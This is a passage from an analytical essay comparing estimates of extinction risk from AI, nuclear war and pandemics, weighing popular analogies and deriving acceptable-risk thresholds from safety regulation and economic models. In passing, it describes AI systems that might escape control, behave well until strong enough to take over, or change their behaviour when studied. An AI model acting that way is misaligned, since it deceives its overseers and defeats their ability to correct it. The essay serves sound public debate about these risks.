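Nuclear war has a much shorter record. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but by the rule that applies to reactors, 80 years without an event rule out only an annual risk above about 4%. The other evidence is mostly near misses, and nobody knows how close they came to war. President Kennedy later guessed that the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had been between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues combine his guess with another, that one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction, and get a risk of at least 1 in 3,000 for that year, more than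 four times their loosest limit for natural causes.

Specialists' forecasts leave the risk of nuclear war uncertain. A 2024 survey, *Can humanity achieve century nuclear peace*, asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The experts' median was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%, or about 0.24% and 0.05% a year. Eighty years of nuclear peace are compatible with either rate. The 1% is hard to reconcile with the tournament, where superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear war kills a tenth of humanity by 2050. They gave nearly twice the probability to an event about 80 times as deadly. The two groups weren't identical, but five extra years can't explain the difference, so even the nuclear figures in the table could be wrong severalfold.

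The 1918 influenza pandemic killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, and diseases that European colonists brought killed about 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas. But ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic alone could cause human extinction. Past epidemics are much weaker evidence about the danger of a pathogen designed to be worse than anything in nature.

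There is no historical record of superintelligent AI. No geological evidence shows how often such systems escape control, and no law of physics limits how often they could. Humanity has never lived alongside superintelligence, so human survival so far doesn't rule out any level of risk from it.

### Disasters with several causes

Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, estimated the chance that each cause will kill more than a million people in a single year within the next ten. It gave 23% for war and 22% for natural pandemics. The group counts a disaster under every cause involved, so if someone used AI to design a virus and released it during a world war, the disaster would count under AI, biological weapons and war. This rule works well for someone who wants to know how dangerous war is, but the estimates can't be added together, as with the MIT–Queensland panel's overlapping categories.

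The risks from AI and pandemics could overlap substantially. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity how likely people are to cause an epidemic that kills 100,000. The median answer was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The additional 1.2 percentage points count as both AI risk and pandemic risk.

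The 2026 panel avoided some of this by asking about catastrophes that AI causes directly, but its experts still disagreed about how far AI's role extends. Those who attributed a large share of the risk to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that one without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial on their own.

Suppose, for illustration, that the panel's 15% consists of 4 percentage points for AI acting on its own, 6 for wars and pandemics that AI helps people to start, and 5 for risks that don't involve AI. AI's share is then 67% if the AI-assisted wars and pandemics count as AI risk, and 27% if they don't. So the panel's two-thirds can't be read as the share from unaligned AI. Ord's 10% is for unaligned AI alone, and he would presumably count a virus that a terrorist designed with AI as an engineered pandemic.

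The superforecasters' median estimates for the listed causes of extinction add up to only 0.47%, compared with the 1% they gave separately for all causes, so double counting doesn't seem to have inflated their total. They may have reserved some probability for unlisted dangers, although medians needn't add up even when each person's answers do.

### Do the rankings overstate the newer risks?

Ord's ranking is nearly the reverse of how good the evidence is for each risk. Asteroids, which astronomers can track, are at the bottom (one in a million), and AI, which has no historical record, is at the top. A sceptic can argue that the difference in evidence produces this order. Researchers have used data to bring their estimates of natural risks down to tiny fractions of a percent, but they have no comparable data to bring an estimate for a new technology below the round percentages that people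 naturally give.

James Fodor's *Critical review of The Precipice* (2020) argues that people often exaggerate risks to humanity, and that this damages the credibility of those who warn about them. Fodor puts the existential risk from unaligned AI over the next century at 0.05%, which is 1/200 of Ord's figure and half of what Ord gives for nuclear war. (Hadshar's post prints this estimate as 0.0005%, probably because 0.05% equals 0.0005.) For extinction by an engineered pandemic, Fodor's estimate is 0.0002%. He says nobody should take these numbers very seriously, and offers them mainly to show how far he disagrees with Ord. His AI estimate also covers only one route to catastrophe. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disputed some of its inputs and reached a substantially higher estimate.

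A survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks gives the sceptics some support. Participants' median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 were 5% from superintelligent AI, 5% from weapons built with molecular nanotechnology and 1% from nuclear war. Nanotechnology has since nearly vanished from such rankings, and Ord includes it among "other" human-made risks that together come to 2%. Participants seem to have rated nanotechnology highly partly because it was new and hard to picture. Later estimates don't provide much of an independent check because, as Aird points out, many of the people who made them had probably seen each other's.

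The best reply is that only a newer risk could be large. If a natural hazard had a 10% chance of ending humanity every century, our ancestors would almost certainly not have survived 2,000 centuries of it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add that a hundred years ago, extinction by nuclear weapons or climate change might have seemed extremely implausible. And unlike molecular nanotechnology, AI already exists. This reply explains why AI could deserve its place at the top, but not whether the right number is 10% or 0.05%, and at 0.05% AI would rank below Ord's estimate for nuclear war.

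Harford has a more practical complaint, that attention to AI distracts people from nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. There is some support for this concern in the panel's forecasts, in which the other dangers don't shrink when AI progresses rapidly.

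## What do the analogies for and against action establish?

Far more people have heard AI compared to an aeroplane with a one in ten chance of crashing than have compared annual risks. People who want to slow AI down also use the analogy of Russian roulette, while people who want to carry on use those of overpopulation on Mars or jet engines. Each analogy applies a judgement about a familiar case to AI, which works only if the two cases are alike in whatever the judgement depends on.

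### The aeroplane and its engineers

Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023), in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, asked readers of the *New York Times* whether they would board an aeroplane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone on it. They wrote that AI companies were racing to put all of humanity on that plane. Yuval Noah Harari is a historian, and Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns about the harms of technology. Raskin also asked the television presenter Lester Holt the same question, and Holt answered "Leave me at the gate!", according to *Video Link*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

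The essay says that half of more than 700 "top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" gave at least a 10% chance of extinction, or similar disempowerment, from future AI systems. The figure comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), an earlier and smaller round of Katja Grace's surveys. The survey had 738 respondents, but AI Impacts invited them because they had published at one of two academic conferences, whether or not they worked for a leading company.

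The 738 respondents also did not all answer the same question. Sundin's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* reports that 149 people answered a question about extinction or disempowerment caused by "future AI advances", with a median of 5%. Another 162 answered a question about humans' inability to control AI, with a median of 10%, and 81 of them gave 10% or more. The newspaper essay presented the second group's answer as if it were a response to something close to the first group's question, and attributed it to everyone surveyed. Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* called the claim false and asked the newspaper for a correction.

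Sundin goes too far in the other direction by calling this a response rate of 4%. He divides the 162 answers by all 4,271 people invited, but only a random subset of respondents saw this question. A random group of 162 is small but usable, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. The "half" also has better support than the essay gives it. On a third question, which 559 people answered, 48% gave at least a 10% chance that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would turn out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". A quarter of respondents put that chance at zero.

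Real flights are far safer than the one in Harari and colleagues' analogy. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. Between 2021 and 2025 there was one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, according to newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026), so a 10% chance of a fatal crash is 560,000 times the normal one. However, this compares a flight lasting a few hours with a risk for which the survey set no deadline. ITTN's *IATA Figures Show 2025 was a Very Safe Year for Air Transport* gives an average fatality risk of 0.12 per million flights over the same five years. At that rate, someone who flew every day for ten years would have about a 1 in 2,300 chance of dying in a crash, and a 10% risk over ten years is about 230 times higher than that.

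The engineers' warning is so alarming because aircraft engineers have good reasons for their numbers. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the design limit came from the accident record, which suggested that failures of aircraft systems caused about four accidents in every 10 million flying hours. The objective became fewer than one per 10 million hours, and dividing that among roughly 100 failures that could each destroy an aircraft allows each a chance of one in a billion per hour. American rules call such a failure "extremely improbable", which the FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) defines as one that nobody expects to happen during the total working life of all aeroplanes of that type. Engineers who gave an aeroplane a 10% chance of crashing would have found a serious fault in it and could identify the part responsible.

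The people in the survey could not point to such a part. Sundin objects that there is no aeroplane, since nobody knows how to build superintelligent AI, and compares asking researchers about its dangers to asking the Wright brothers in 1903 about the safety of a jumbo jet. This objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now. AI has advanced a long way since, and some of the people who put the risk at 10% or more now work on the most capable systems, although they are still making forecasts about a machine that nobody has designed.

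Axios adapted the analogy in September 2026, after Hubinger's post. In its version, Boeing's head of safety tells passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't know how to make it safe. This is much closer to Hubinger's position, which was about future systems. It also changes the conclusion, because passengers have no reason to get off today's flight but good reason to ask why Boeing is building the next aircraft.

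Both versions leave out what the passengers stand to gain. Holt could stay at the gate because missing a flight does little harm. Respondents to the 2022 survey gave an "extremely good" outcome a mean probability of 24%, against 14% for an extremely bad one. Someone who might die without something at the destination could reasonably board a plane that Holt would refuse. Staying at the gate also offers no protection if a rival airline takes off with everyone on board. The analogy therefore supports slowing down only for people who think that waiting does little harm and that the other builders can be made to wait too.

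### Russian roulette and the useful disaster

Stuart Russell objects that AI companies are exposing people to a risk they did not agree to take. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", which he considered a total dereliction of duty. Pulling the trigger once with one bullet in six chambers carries about a 17% chance of death, close to the AI researchers' mean answer in 2023. The revolver would need ten chambers to match Hubinger's minimum of 10%, and about 260 to match the superforecasters' 0.38%.

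Russell's point still holds after most of these changes to the revolver, because it is also wrong to point a gun with 260 chambers at a stranger's head. But consent can't be required for every risk, however small, since drivers endanger pedestrians every day without asking them. Societies allow such risks when they are low, the activity is useful and a government has set rules for it. Russell's accusation therefore depends on two further premises, that the risk is well above what people normally impose on each other and that governments haven't made suitable rules. The first premise is true on most published estimates.

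A defender of the companies would reply that playing Russian roulette gains nothing, whereas AI might cure diseases. That is a fair objection to the analogy, though a surgeon who expects to save a patient still has to ask first. Bove (2026) reports in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* that Russell believes the heads of the main AI companies, unlike gamblers, all want to stop but can't do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would replace them. If so, appealing to their consciences will achieve little, which is why Russell addressed governments.

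He also told NDTV about an unnamed chief executive who thought the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, because it would get governments to regulate. The story is meant to persuade listeners that governments should act before such a disaster. It is weak evidence, because it is one man's account of a private remark and nobody can check it. Its prediction about politics could also be wrong in several ways. A smaller disaster might not come first, or governments might respond to it by regulating the wrong thing. Good safety measures could also prevent the smaller disaster that would have served as a warning, as in Cappelen and colleagues' story of the city that is saved. The LEAP experts do expect smaller disasters, but one that only cost money might change much less than Chernobyl did.

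### Mars and jet engines

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought both problems were too far away to be worth anyone's time. His argument assumes both that the problem is distant and that the work can wait until it is close. Settlers on Mars could wait to deal with overpopulation because the population would grow slowly and visibly.

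Ng's analogy has become weaker as AI researchers have brought their forecasts forward. In 2016 they gave even odds that AI would outperform people at every task by 2061. That date moved only to 2059 in the 2022 survey, but to 2047 a year later, and the safety leaders' date for similar AI is 2033. In Russell's version of the analogy, humanity is already preparing to move everyone to Mars, and nobody has considered what they will breathe. This fits the present better, because companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on developing AI. His version supports checking whether such AI would be dangerous before building it, but doesn't show that it would be.

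Yann LeCun's analogy contains a more serious argument. In a 2024 post on X, he compared calls to control superintelligent AI to a demand in 1925 for urgent work on the safety of aircraft that carry hundreds of people across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Nobody could have made such aircraft safe before the jet engine was invented. People now fly halfway round the world in twin-engine jets, which LeCun credits to decades of careful engineering and gradual improvement rather than any special recipe for safety.

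LeCun is right that flying has become safer, and it is still improving. The rate of fatal accidents fell from one per 3.5 million flights ten years ago to one per 5.6 million recently. But engineers learned much of what made flying safer by investigating crashes, which they could do because each crash killed only a tiny share of humanity. LeCun's optimism therefore depends on AI failing in small ways before it can fail in a large one, and on the small failures showing how to prevent the large one. He expects this because he thinks capable AI will develop gradually from systems less intelligent than a cat. People who fear that a system will behave well until it is strong enough to take over expect its early record to be misleadingly reassuring. The history of aviation can't settle this disagreement about how AI will behave.

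Engineering also works badly when managers don't want to hear the result. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) describes the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers at the company that made its booster rockets had warned six months earlier that the rubber seals could fail, and on the day before the launch they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while engineers at the agency told the physicist Richard Feynman that the actual rate was about 1 in 100. The shuttles flew 135 missions in all, and two were lost, or about one in every 68 flights.

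Price notes that the shuttle had institutions responsible for deciding whether it was safe, and that AI has no equivalent. LeCun's jets had such institutions too. They became safe under some of the strictest rules in any industry, including the one-in-a-billion limit, so they are a poor example for people who argue that AI should be left alone.

### Pascal's mugging

Sceptics sometimes dismiss the argument about extinction as a case of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Yudkowsky devised in 2007 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed. An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back twice the money tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer until the reward, multiplied by even a tiny chance that he is honest, exceeds the value of the wallet. Handing it over would still be foolish. Sceptics say the case for AI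 safety works the same way, with an enormous loss in place of the enormous reward, and makes people give in to a threat they have no good reason to believe.

Whether the charge fits depends on the probability and on whose lives count. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that extinction would prevent the lives of a quadrillion future people.

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths among 8 billion people alive | Expected loss of future lives |
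|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 8 | 1 million |
| 0.38% (superforecasters, by 2100) | about 30 million | 3.8 trillion |
| 10% | 800 million | 100 trillion |

A one-in-a-billion risk of extinction amounts to about eight expected deaths among people alive today. American regulators value preventing a death at very roughly $10 million, so removing the risk would be worth about $80 million, which gives a government a modest reason to act. Such a small risk would call for vast sacrifices only if we also counted future lives, and someone can raise their number as easily as the mugger raises his offer. A 10% risk, or a much smaller one, would justify strong action even from someone who cared only about their own family. Yudkowsky puts the risk above 95%, so he isn't relying on a tiny probability.

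The sceptic can restate the charge in two ways. The first is to say that the 10% estimate, like the mugger's claims, has no evidence behind it. That may be true, but then the argument is about whether the estimate is any good, and calling it a mugging adds nothing. The second is to say that even if the risk is large, a single donor or researcher might reduce it by only one part in a billion. This is a better use of the analogy and a real difficulty for individuals who choose a career to reduce the risk, but it matters much less for a government that can pass a law.

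Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* makes a related complaint, that once a calculation includes extinction, almost any sacrifice to prevent it seems tolerable, although an outcome's severity is little evidence of its probability. Price draws nearly the opposite lesson from severity, that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can ignore it. These positions are compatible, since Price describes when to take a danger seriously and the article warns about what people do next. Without a lower limit on probability, though, Price's rule would oblige people to listen to every mugger who threatens a large enough disaster. Price suggests a limit based on commercial flights, about one in 10 million of which has a serious accident. He treats this rate as a crude upper bound on an acceptable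 risk from AI that threatens the species, and the superforecasters' estimate is 38,000 times higher.

### The cost of fearing nuclear power

People who favour carrying on with AI also draw an analogy with nuclear power. They argue that accidents such as Chernobyl frightened governments into giving up a technology that was safer than the coal it would have replaced, and that more people died as a result. Several studies support this. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's reactor closures after the Fukushima accident of 2011 caused more than 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, because the country burned more fossil fuel instead. At that rate, the closures would cause more deaths in four years than the 4,000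 that Russell attributes to Chernobyl.

In Japan, most of the deaths came from the cold. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that shutting the country's reactors raised electricity prices, which led people to use less heating and caused about 1,280 additional deaths in 21 large cities between 2011 and 2014. Those cities have 28% of Japan's population, so the national total could be around 4,600. Their paper gives figures of about 1,230 deaths from the evacuation and 130 projected deaths from radiation. The evacuation was also partly a result of caution.

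These are model estimates rather than counts, but they are strong evidence that avoiding a risk can kill people. To apply the lesson to AI, one would have to show that slowing it down would also kill many people and that the danger avoided is comparatively small. The cases differ most on the second condition. By 2011, thousands of reactor-years of operation had shown that a bad nuclear accident kills thousands of people at most, whereas the dispute about AI is over whether its worst accident would kill everyone.

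Germany and Japan also switched off reactors that were already supplying electricity. Most proposals to slow AI would restrict larger systems that don't exist yet and leave today's in use, so the loss would be future benefits, such as earlier access to new medicines. Those benefits could be very large, but estimating them requires the same kind of forecasting that sceptics distrust in estimates of extinction risk.

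### Could an atomic bomb set fire to the air?

Both sides of the debate tell the story of the physicists who asked whether an atomic bomb would destroy the world. In 1942 about eight of them were meeting in Berkeley to discuss bomb design, as Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, recalled in an interview that Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, reproduces. Edward Teller asked what the heat of the explosion would do to the air. Most of the air is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy made neighbouring nuclei fuse too, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer was worried enough to travel to see his superior, Arthur Compton. (Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates this to July 1943, but Bethe's account puts it a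 year earlier.)

Bethe worked on the problem and soon found such a reaction extremely unlikely. Teller then gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, and they set out the full argument with Cloyd Marvin in a report dated August 1946. The bomb had exploded a year earlier, so their reasoning before the explosion may have been somewhat different.

The report examines whether hot air would gain energy from fusion faster than it lost it. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region gains more energy than it loses. The main loss comes from electrons, which take up energy from the nuclei and radiate it away through the transparent air. Wherever the physicists were unsure of a quantity, they chose the value that made ignition most likely. For instance, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse every time they collide with enough energy. The losses were still larger than the gains at every temperature.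 At extreme temperatures they were only about twice as large, but heating enough air to that point would have taken a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, and at that scale another kind of energy loss would stop the reaction.

The report's conclusion is less certain than its calculation. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) notes that it leaves open a "distant probability" that the air could burn in some more complicated way, and that it recommends further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Before the report was written, the physicists at the test had treated the idea as a joke. Enrico Fermi took bets on whether the explosion would destroy the world, which at first annoyed General Leslie Groves, the head of the project. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), Groves later decided the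 joke had calmed people's nerves.

The best-known number in the story is also the most doubtful. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview in which Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Kent can't see how any calculation could have produced such a number, because the 1946 report contains no probability and nothing from which to derive one. Bethe said Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and in 2000 he suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up. Nautilus adds that many of Compton's quotations in the article repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, which casts doubt on how much of the article came from an interview.

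Kent still thinks Compton probably gave the three-in-a-million figure, because Compton never corrected the article, even though it portrayed him as gambling with the future of humanity. If he did give it, we know what risk he would have accepted, but not how large the risk was. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. The physicist Max Tegmark has since named a proposal for AI companies after Compton.

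Bethe wrote in the 1970s that igniting the atmosphere was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Soon after the war he had been more careful. Time reported that he told a Senate committee it seemed extremely unlikely. Both statements can be right. If the physics was correct, the air could not burn, so the only risk was that the physicists had made a mistake. Such mistakes do happen. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would hardly react. An outsider in 1945 could sensibly have wanted a probability for such an error, but that probability would have been a judgement about people, much like today's estimates for AI.

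The physicists could do the calculation because they were asking about one specific process, and they already understood the forces between nuclei and how hot electrons radiate. Where they lacked measurements, they could assume the worst and still get a clear answer. Later researchers could also check their work. In 1979, two physicists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and seawater with twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as it has.

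Nobody can do this for superintelligent AI. No equation connects a system's training to the goals it ends up with, and assuming the worst about those goals simply gives extinction as the result. AI systems also sometimes change their behaviour when someone studies them, which nitrogen does not.

The Newswire article uses the events of 1942 to argue that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and that people who warn about AI should supply it. But its own example suggests that the builders should investigate the danger. Teller supplied a question and a rough calculation, and the people building the bomb took on the job of answering it before they tested anything. People who want to slow AI down draw that lesson, and add that the AI companies have no comparable answer. They do have to admit that the fear in 1942 was mistaken, and that the physicists kept working while they looked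 into it.

### Which analogies bear on the probability?

The jet engine and Mars analogies bear directly on how likely extinction is. If AI first fails in small, instructive ways, as aircraft did, the risk is lower, and if superhuman AI is as remote as overpopulation on Mars, the risk in the next decade is close to zero. Evidence could support or undermine both claims, and much of the evidence on timing already counts against Ng. The ignition story shows that bringing the probability near zero would take a tested theory of the process that people fear.

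The aeroplane analogy is a reminder of how large a 10% risk is when the outcome is death, but its figure comes from the survey or from Hubinger, and the analogy doesn't make it more reliable. Russian roulette is a moral objection to imposing a risk on people who haven't agreed to it, and the objection holds at 1% as well as at 17%. The history of nuclear power is an argument about benefits, and of the analogies on either side it gives the best reason to count the deaths that a delay might cause. Pascal's mugging is a warning about calculations that combine a tiny probability with an unlimited loss, so it applies to few of the estimates people actually give. The executive's remark about Chernobyl only illustrates how pessimistic one unnamed person was about governments.

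## How much extinction risk would be acceptable?

Comparing AI with other risks doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable, a decision that regulators of dangerous industries have made many times. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found that they had used three main methods: looking at the risks people take in daily life, copying another industry's limit, and weighing harms against benefits. Most regulators seem to have copied another industry's limit. For AI, this method gives limits so low that no developer could show it had met them, while weighing harms against benefits has given acceptable risk levels from about 2% to 97%. Neither method determines who has the right to take the risk.

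### Extending the limits on large accidents

Safety rules set an individual limit, which caps one person's chance of dying in a year, and a societal limit, which caps how often a single accident may kill many people. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, an online textbook, describes a societal limit as a line with a starting point and a slope. The slope determines how much stricter the limit gets as the number of deaths rises. With a slope of 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer, so the expected number of deaths stays the same. With a slope of 2, it has to be a hundred times rarer, which reflects an extra aversion to large disasters.

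Britain's guideline is a single point on such a line. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the country's workplace safety regulator, classes the risk from a hazardous site as intolerable if an accident there could kill 50 or more people more often than once in 5,000 years. The Dutch rule is a full line with a slope of 2. The yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least n people at one site must stay below 0.001/n². The Netherlands first applied this rule to filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas, and later to other hazardous sites.

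Neither country meant its rule for human extinction, but the arithmetic is easy. Extending the British guideline to eight billion deaths with a slope of 1 gives

(1/5,000) × (50/8,000,000,000) ≈ 1.25 × 10⁻¹²,

or about 1 in a trillion a year. The Dutch rule gives

0.001/(8,000,000,000)² ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻²³.

The table compares these results with some looser limits.

| Rule | Highest extinction risk per year | Expected deaths per year at that risk |
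|---|---|---|
| British nuclear limit on one person's risk | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| Individual limit that many regulators share | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| "Asteroid test" (explained below) | 1 in a billion | 8 |
| British guideline, extended | about 1 in a trillion | 0.01 |
| Dutch rule, extended | about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ | about 10⁻¹³ |

The first two rows use individual limits that Koessler and colleagues report. Extinction kills everyone, so each person's risk equals the risk of extinction, and a limit on individual risk alone would allow extinction once in a million years on average. Regulators accept that level for reactors because few people live close enough to one to face it. The risk to each individual is also tiny, since a constant risk of 1 in a million a year shortens the average life by about a day, according to TU Delft. A risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, roughly a 10% chance of extinction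 over a century, shortens it by more than three years.

The two extended rules differ by a factor of 80 billion, mostly because of the slope. The British guideline doesn't specify a slope, so the slope of 1 is an assumption. A slope of 2 from the same starting point would make the limit for eight billion deaths 160 million times lower. Regulators also disagree about much smaller accidents. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year.

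When HSE estimated the risks around some 1,400 hazardous sites, about 50 exceeded the British guideline, so in practice it is not a hard limit. Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, operators have to reduce an intolerable risk almost regardless of cost, and they have to make even a tolerable one "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An AI developer under this system would have to keep improving safety until further measures cost grossly more than they were worth.

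No developer could show that its AI met the extended limits. Under the rule that applies to reactors, a developer would need about 2.4 trillion years without an extinction, more than 170 times the age of the universe, to support the British figure with 95% confidence. A calculation couldn't prove that the limits were met either, because calculations contain mistakes. Suppose a study estimates the annual risk at 1 in a trillion but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a serious error, in which case the real risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 1 in 10 million, nearly all of it from the possible error.

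The extended limits are also lower than the natural risk of extinction. Kent describes an "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk if it is smaller than the risk of extinction by asteroid, about 1 in a billion a year. That is 800 times the extended British limit, so cutting AI risk from 1 in a billion to 1 in a trillion would hardly change humanity's total risk. Kent points out that the test assumes people either can't avoid the asteroid risk or find it small enough to tolerate. Governments pay astronomers to look for asteroids, which suggests they don't find it entirely tolerable. Kent doubts that such criteria have anything like general support.

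The asteroid test happens to match the stricter of Russell's two limits for extinction. Nearly every published estimate of AI risk exceeds both limits, so it makes no difference to those estimates which one is right. It matters much more whether the benefits of AI could justify a far looser limit.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for rapid growth. He assumes that AI raises incomes by 10% a year but carries a constant annual risk of killing everyone, and that society chooses how many years to run it.

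Jones measures both the risk and the benefit of AI in terms of consumption. A typical American valuation puts a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times the $40,000 that an average person consumes in a year. If the risk is 1% a year, running AI for another year has an expected cost of 6% of a year's consumption (1% of six years' worth) and a gain of 10%, so it is worth doing. If the risk is 2%, the expected cost rises to 12%, and society should stop at once.

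Even if the annual risk is only 1%, society should eventually stop running AI, because people value their lives more as they get richer. It should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, and how soon that happens depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, which economists call logarithmic utility, society should run AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accept a one in three chance of extinction along the way. If each doubling adds only half as much well-being as the one before, society should stop after four and a half years, when incomes have risen by 57% and the total risk has reached 4%.

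Jones says he made up the 1% and 2%, so he uses a second model to calculate the largest one-off risk worth taking. The table shows the results. "Longer lives" means that AI halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| How fast extra income loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Unlimited income | Unlimited income, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
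| Slowly (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| Faster (each doubling adds half as much as the last) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| Faster still (each doubling adds a quarter as much) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In the lower two rows, unlimited income adds little because well-being has a ceiling. In the middle row, a year of life at today's American income scores 6 and the ceiling is 7, so infinite wealth can make life at most a sixth better. Ordinary growth would provide part of that gain anyway. The top row has almost no ceiling, and with fully logarithmic utility, any risk short of certain extinction would be acceptable in the model in exchange for infinite income. Jones finds that unappealing, and much of the economic literature supports assumptions like those in the lower rows.

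Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more, because extra years don't lose value the way extra income does. For someone in the middle row, a 10% risk of extinction is unacceptable even in exchange for unlimited wealth, but well worth taking if AI also doubles lifespans.

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the middle row's limit for unlimited income falls from 7% to 3%, since humanity has more to lose. But the limit with longer lives rises from 30% to 91%, since all later generations would live longer too. That result depends on the strong assumption that without this AI, average lifespans would never exceed 100 years. If ordinary medicine would double lifespans within a century or two, taking the gamble now would gain much less.

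*The Economics of p(doom)* extends the model to a risk that grows with AI's output. If extra income loses value faster than in the logarithmic case, the planner tolerates very little of this risk, no matter how much AI speeds up growth.

Jones also notes that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and accounting for that would lower the limits. The model also omits the option of making AI safer first. Jones suggests it may be best to wait until the risk can't be reduced further before applying calculations like his. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a summary and extension for non-economists, adds the option of pausing. Houlden found an error in the code in August 2025, and the corrected version recommends a pause in some cases.

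### Surgery for a fatal condition

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), who did much to establish the study of existential risk, takes the argument from longer lives much further. He likens building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. A patient with severe heart disease has a small chance of dying on any given day, and these chances add up. An operation might kill the patient at once, but if it succeeded, the patient would live many more years. In the analogy, everyone's fatal condition is ageing and disease, and about 170,000 people die every day.

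People alive today can expect about 40 more years on average. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, rather than never, raises life expectancy if

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

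These figures are labelled "acceptable" risks in a table in the paper, but this first model leaves out a lot. Bostrom says few people would accept a coin toss that either doubles their remaining life or kills them. The model also ignores that patients can wait for a better surgeon. In his next model, therefore, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year while people go on dying of other causes. The delays in the table are Bostrom's own figures, and the second column follows from his assumptions.

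| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk at which waiting stops paying | Delay if the risk starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting to launch AI is worthwhile as long as each year of delay reduces the risk by more than the chance of dying during that year. If safety progress is slow, waiting gains little, so this reasoning favors launching early, even though AI would still be very dangerous.

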